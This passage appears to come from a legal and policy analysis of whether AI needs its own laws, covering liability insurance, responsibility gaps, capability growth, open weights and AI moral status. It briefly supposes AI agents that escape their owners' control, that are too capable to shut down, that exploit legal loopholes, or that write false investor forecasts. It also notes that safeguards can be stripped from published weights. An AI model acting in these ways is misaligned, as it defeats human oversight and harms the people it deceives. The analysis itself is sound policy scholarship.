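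The comparison is limited because a reactor does one job in one place, where an inspector can visit it, while AI, as Hatz notes, is software with uses across the whole economy. Hatz adds that private companies lead its development and that governments do not agree about its dangers as they did after the bombing of Hiroshima. For insurers, the lack of knowledge about how AI could fail may matter more than any of these differences. Engineers could work out how a reactor might fail and how far the radiation would spread. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that researchers do not fully understand how AI systems work or how to control them. This makes it hard for insurers to set a premium, because nobody can describe the failures they would be covering.

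Of the older claims, the case for licensing print is the most similar to this one, because Pope Leo X also thought that punishment would come after the damage had spread. But Leo feared that books would persuade people, and readers can reject a bad book in a way that nobody can refuse an epidemic. England also twice went without print licensing and survived, so its supporters could learn from experience. An advocate who fears a single irreversible disaster cannot show that the old rule has already failed, and it would be unreasonable to make him wait until it does.

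Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, argue that judges have long dealt with complex and dangerous things such as industrial machinery, drugs and aircraft. The examples of drugs and aircraft weaken their argument, because governments also require approval before a new drug is sold or a new type of airliner carries passengers. Dickinson and Frazier do concede that new risks to society as a whole may justify narrow, temporary statutes.

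A compulsory insurance statute would target the gap between the harm and the developer's wealth. Ball instead proposes that private bodies, authorized and supervised by the government, certify developers who volunteer. Certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. Reactor owners received similar protection in 1957, but it came with guaranteed money for victims, and a version for AI would need the same. Insurance cannot cover harm too large for any insurer, so the argument does support advance safety requirements for the very worst cases, but not for everything that legislators call catastrophic. SB 53 sets the threshold at 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage, and a company as rich as Google could pay a judgment of that size.

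### Acts without a guilty mind

Fraud and theft generally require someone who knew what they were doing. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) describes a founder who leaves a new company's work to unsupervised AI agents. One agent gathers data from websites, perhaps against their terms of use. Another searches patents for product ideas. A third prepares glowing forecasts for investors. If the forecasts are false, a human employee who wrote them might be guilty of fraud, but the agent is not a legal person and the founder may not have known they were false.

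Brensing's *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) calls such cases "responsibility gaps" and gives three examples, which are weaker than Kolt's. Patent offices in several countries refused to accept a program as an inventor, but this left an invention unpatented and did not deprive any victim of a remedy. When a self-driving car crashes, its manufacturer can be liable for a defect that nobody intended. After automated trading contributed to a sudden collapse of American share prices in May 2010, regulators introduced automatic pauses in the trading of individual stocks, which work whether or not anyone meant to cause a fall.

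Brensing has a better case in two situations that researchers at Google DeepMind have described: an "escaped" AI that its owner can no longer control, and an "orphan" AI whose owner has disappeared. Maritime law has long dealt with the second problem by letting a court seize a ship and sell it to pay for damage the ship has done, even if the owner never appears. But a ship is valuable and hard to hide, whereas a program may run on rented computers and leave copies elsewhere. The economists Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh have therefore suggested that AI agents might hold assets of their own, which a court could seize.

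Brensing would go further and give AI systems a limited legal personality. Each system would run a company with a narrow purpose, owned by a second, human-controlled company that would bear final responsibility for it. Brensing is developing a trial with ordinary limited companies under existing European law, which suggests the scheme may need little new law. The law professor Lynn LoPucki has warned against companies run by algorithms because owners could use them to evade responsibility. The human-controlled company in Brensing's design would prevent this, so most of the benefit seems to come from keeping people responsible rather than from the AI's legal personality.

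The dispute over intermediaries is the nearest precedent. Kenneth Zeran could not find the person who had wronged him, so he sued AOL, and the court had to decide whether it was liable instead. That person was a stranger to AOL, but an AI agent does work that somebody chose to give it, which is a stronger reason to hold the user or developer responsible.

One changed rule would cover most cases by making whoever puts an AI agent to work liable for what it does, as an employer is for an employee. Employers can escape liability when an employee acts purely for his own ends, and legislators would have to decide whether an agent ever does. They have already found a simple way around an agent's lack of intent. As Kolt notes, SB 53 and the RAISE Act both refer to conduct that would be a crime such as murder or theft if "committed by a human".

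### When people are no longer the most capable lawyers

Kolt's main argument is much broader. Lawyers have always assumed that humans are the most capable actors the law governs, and that humans are the ones who use, write and enforce it. Kolt expects advanced AI agents to take on all these roles, and some have begun to. In 2023 a Brazilian city passed a water meter law that ChatGPT had written. Some American judges have used AI to help draft opinions. Anthropic lists several Claude models as authors of the "constitution" that guides Claude's behavior.

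Agents may be hard to punish. Developers have little reason to build in penalties that would cost them money, and an agent that is more capable than its pursuers may be impossible to shut down. Even if officials could punish an agent, the threat might not deter it, because its motives may be quite unlike those of a person or a company. Kolt therefore looks to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who thought a healthy legal system depends on people who accept its rules as standards for their own conduct. Without that acceptance, an agent might exploit every gap in the rules. The security researcher Bruce Schneier imagines an AI given all the world's financial information and laws and told to make as much profit as it legally can. He expects it would find loopholes too complicated for anyone to notice. Nobody knows how to make an agent accept rules in Hart's sense, or how to tell whether it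 does.

Agents that make law would cause other problems. Most would run on a few models, so one model's errors could appear in many statutes and judgments. Agents might change rules faster than people could learn them, or write rules too demanding for people to follow. If agents also detected and punished every minor offense, nobody could practice civil disobedience or break an unjust law long enough to challenge it.

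The argument is similar in scope to the claim that the internet lay beyond territorial law, since both hold that the basic assumptions of a legal order have failed. Johnson and Post, however, relied on a technical limit that location software soon removed, while nobody expects computers to become slower than people again. Kolt also wants agents to obey human law rather than have their own. The Stationers' Company is a closer parallel for the danger of agents writing their own rules. For decades a royal court enforced the guild's bylaws against its competitors. This ended in 1641 because Parliament still had the power to abolish the court.

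Critics doubt that advanced AI is different enough to need new frameworks. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the tendency to treat AI like "a separate species" and compare AI to electricity. In *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi trace that tendency to the science fiction of the 1990s. This history does little to show whether the tendency is mistaken, because an idea from fiction can still be true.

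Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, make a stronger reply because they concede more. They call advanced AI transformative, expect it to improve quickly, and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. But they think human organizations will set the pace of its effects. AI might speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials would still take years. They regard existing institutions as an important source of stability but think they need serious reform.

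This argument is persuasive about agents that might make law on their own, since a legislature must choose to adopt an agent's draft. It is less reassuring about tired judges and officials who welcome the help. For them, it would be enough at first to require that a named person make each legal decision and answer for it. The European Union already has a limited rule of this kind. Since 2018 its data-protection law has generally barred purely automated decisions with serious effects on a person, and in 2023 its highest court held that an automated credit score can count as such a decision if lenders rely on it heavily. The weakness of such rules is that a person may sign a decision without reading it. If agents became as capable as Kolt expects, a signature would protect nobody, and the case for rebuilding legal institutions would be much stronger.

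### Faster than legislatures

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks their "time horizon", the length of task they complete with a 50% success rate, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that time horizons on METR's tasks, most of which involve software, double about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and had reached as much as 27 hours by November 2026. The European Union postponed its first duties for high-risk AI by sixteen months, during which the horizon would grow more than twentyfold if the trend continued.

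AI also seems to be speeding up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's main conclusion is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounts for most of the increase.

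The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared METR-based estimates with figures from inside two companies. For tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

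Models also do worse on work that is hard to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models designed new tests for AI, METR's staff found none of them useful. In a separate experiment by Kapoor and his colleagues, expert reviewers rejected the research papers AI agents had written. Lawmakers should therefore expect the fastest change in work where success is easy to check, such as coding. Breaking into computers is also easy to check, so models' weakness at other work is less reassuring than it may seem.

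It isn't obvious that the speed of AI development calls for more legislation. Chesterman cites a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. A government can easily control a technology early on but doesn't yet know what harm it will do, and by the time it knows, control has become difficult. Dickinson and Frazier conclude that legislators should usually wait, because bad statutes tend to stay in force. They criticize the RAISE Act and SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, for singling out models by the computing power used to train them, since ordinary models will soon pass any fixed threshold. Ball adds that some thresholds would have missed the first "reasoning" models, which owed much of their ability to later training. He would regulate frontier companies instead of particular models, which SB 53 partly does through its revenue test.

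Dickinson and Frazier would leave most problems to judges, who can adjust general standards such as reasonable care as facts accumulate. But judges also make rules that last for decades, such as the Supreme Court's rule exempting remote sellers from collecting sales tax, which stood from 1967 to 2018. Judges can also take a long time to produce any rule. The suit over Sewell Setzer's death ended almost two years after he died, without a verdict.

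If politicians insist on legislating, Dickinson and Frazier recommend a sunset clause, which ends a law unless legislators renew it, and a sunrise clause, which delays a law until officials can enforce it. They also want a compulsory review of whether the law worked. The European postponement was in effect a late sunrise clause, since the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. Dickinson and Frazier doubt that politicians will have the patience for these measures, though Parliament put an expiry date in the Licensing Act of 1662 and Congress put one in its nuclear insurance law.

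The sales-tax dispute is the closest precedent for the argument from speed. The Supreme Court designed its rule for the mail-order business and kept it after conditions had changed. A rule about AI could go out of date within a year, which is a reason to let officials revise its details. But officials can also use that flexibility against companies, as the Federal Communications Commission did to ABC with its broad power over licenses. The argument from speed therefore bears more on how to write a law than on whether AI needs its own regime.

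It also supports disclosure, because legislators cannot keep up with developments they don't know about. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors. A company may have good reason to hide such evidence from rivals, but that reason does not apply to a government office that can keep secrets.

### Weights that nobody can recall

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer watch for misuse or withdraw the model, as it could if it kept the model on its own servers. Ball notes that anyone with the weights can remove the model's safeguards, often with little computing power. Hatz reports that this risk has no direct nuclear parallel. Every new bomb needs more uranium or plutonium, which governments can guard, but copying a file takes almost no resources.

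The encryption disputes offer the best comparison for AI. Once Phil Zimmermann's encryption program was abroad, no American rule could recall it, and a rule on model weights would likewise bind only developers within a government's reach. But Zimmermann wrote the first version alone, while only a few rich companies can train a frontier model, and officials know who they are. The harm would also be different, because officials feared that encryption would hide messages from them, whereas a model without safeguards might help someone attack a power grid.

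Control over a few companies would not last. Ball expects a capability that is expensive today to cost about a tenth as much within a year, so a rule could delay the spread of dangerous abilities but probably not prevent it. Kapoor and his colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they would put more effort into resilience, meaning a society's ability to withstand misuse. The two approaches complement each other, since a delay is useful mainly if people use it to fix what an attacker might exploit.

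In 2025 Ball thought the benefits of open frontier models, such as wider access for researchers, probably outweighed the added risk, though he warned that this could change. The EU's AI Act exempts openly released models from some duties, unless they are powerful enough to pose a "systemic risk".

The argument supports one narrow rule, testing a model for a few specific dangerous abilities before anyone publishes its weights. That would be a form of licensing before publication, which has a poor record. But the usual alternative, punishment afterwards, is unusually weak here because the people who misuse the model may be strangers in other countries, and a judge cannot order the return of every copy. Models that stay on their developers' servers do not raise this problem.

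### Whether a machine could be wronged

The last argument concerns what people might owe to AI systems. Lawyers divide the world into persons, who have rights, and things, which persons own. If an AI system had experiences or interests, its owner might wrong it, and could do so to millions of copies. Nobody can yet tell whether any system has them. Brensing argues that this uncertainty calls for precautions, as it does in environmental policy, and that societies need more choices than "complete control or complete exclusion".

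Brensing separates moral status, which concerns what people owe to a being, from legal agency, which concerns whether it can own property, make contracts and be liable for debts. Most people believe animals have moral status, but animals do not have legal agency. The reverse is true of companies. The distinction is useful because the case for legal agency does not depend on consciousness, and evidence of consciousness would not show that an AI system should be able to sign contracts.

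The evidence so far is indirect. Brensing cites studies that found empathy in rats and signs that bees can judge their own uncertainty, and infers that such abilities do not need a human brain. That seems right, but rats and bees have nerve cells and bodies that evolved to stay alive, and software is much further from any being known to feel.

The claim that no existing category could fit advanced AI is also exaggerated. Many countries forbid cruelty to animals without treating them as persons, and lawmakers can extend that protection as evidence arrives. In 2022, after scientists reviewed the research, the British Parliament included octopuses and crabs in a law that requires the government to consider animals' welfare.

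Human embryos are a closer precedent. Louise Brown, the first person conceived by in vitro fertilization, was born in England in 1978. In 1984 a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended that researchers not keep a living embryo longer than 14 days, and Parliament adopted the limit in 1990. The committee did not have to decide whether an embryo is a person, and Tennessee's supreme court later avoided the same question in a dispute over frozen embryos. The comparison fails because the committee could point to a visible stage of growth at about the fifteenth day, and nobody has found such a marker in an AI model. Embryos are also easy to count, while a program can run as many copies, as Friedman foresaw, and it is unclear whether a thousand copies would have one set of interests or a thousand.

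Idaho barred legal personhood for AI in 2022, and Utah did so in 2024. These laws deal with agency and would not prevent a later rule against cruelty, just as the law can protect animals without making them persons. On present evidence, the argument supports research and perhaps some inexpensive precautions. If the evidence became strong, legislators would have to make the largest change of the six, reconsidering the ownership, sale and deletion of AI systems all at once.

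### One framework or many rules

Liu, Maas and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Disruption*, criticize dealing with AI's problems one at a time, which they compare to whack-a-mole. Their example is the first bans on deepfakes, realistic fake videos made with AI. In 2019 Virginia banned pornographic ones, and California dealt with deceptive political ones in elections. They object that this focus on video ignored fake text and fakes made with simpler tools. Their criticism is fair, but a narrow ban still helps the people it covers, and legislators can pass another when fake text proves harmful.

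Parra-Orlandoni and her colleagues want to replace existing frameworks completely. They argue that lawmakers are caught in an "analogy trap", treating AI sometimes as a product, sometimes as a platform and sometimes as infrastructure, which creates conflicting duties. They would recognize some AI systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises, and design checks and balances among the four. They argue that these systems exercise power, for instance when they screen job applicants or decide on loans, but do not claim that the systems are persons.

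But a bank chooses its lending software, decides how far to rely on it and keeps the profit. Treating the software as the actor could make it harder to hold the bank responsible. The Canadian tribunal refused to make that mistake when Air Canada blamed its chatbot. Treating software as the actor would fit better if systems acted without anyone in charge of them, like the escaped and orphan AIs that Brensing discusses.

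Parra-Orlandoni and her colleagues cite cryptocurrency as another case in which borrowed categories failed. American officials treat Bitcoin as property for tax purposes and as a commodity when regulating trading, and they treat some other digital assets as securities. This is less confused than it sounds, because tax collectors and market regulators need to know different things about the same asset. English law did have a gap, because a digital token fitted neither of the two traditional kinds of personal property. Parliament closed it in 2025 with an Act whose single operative sentence provides that a thing can be property even if it belongs to neither kind.
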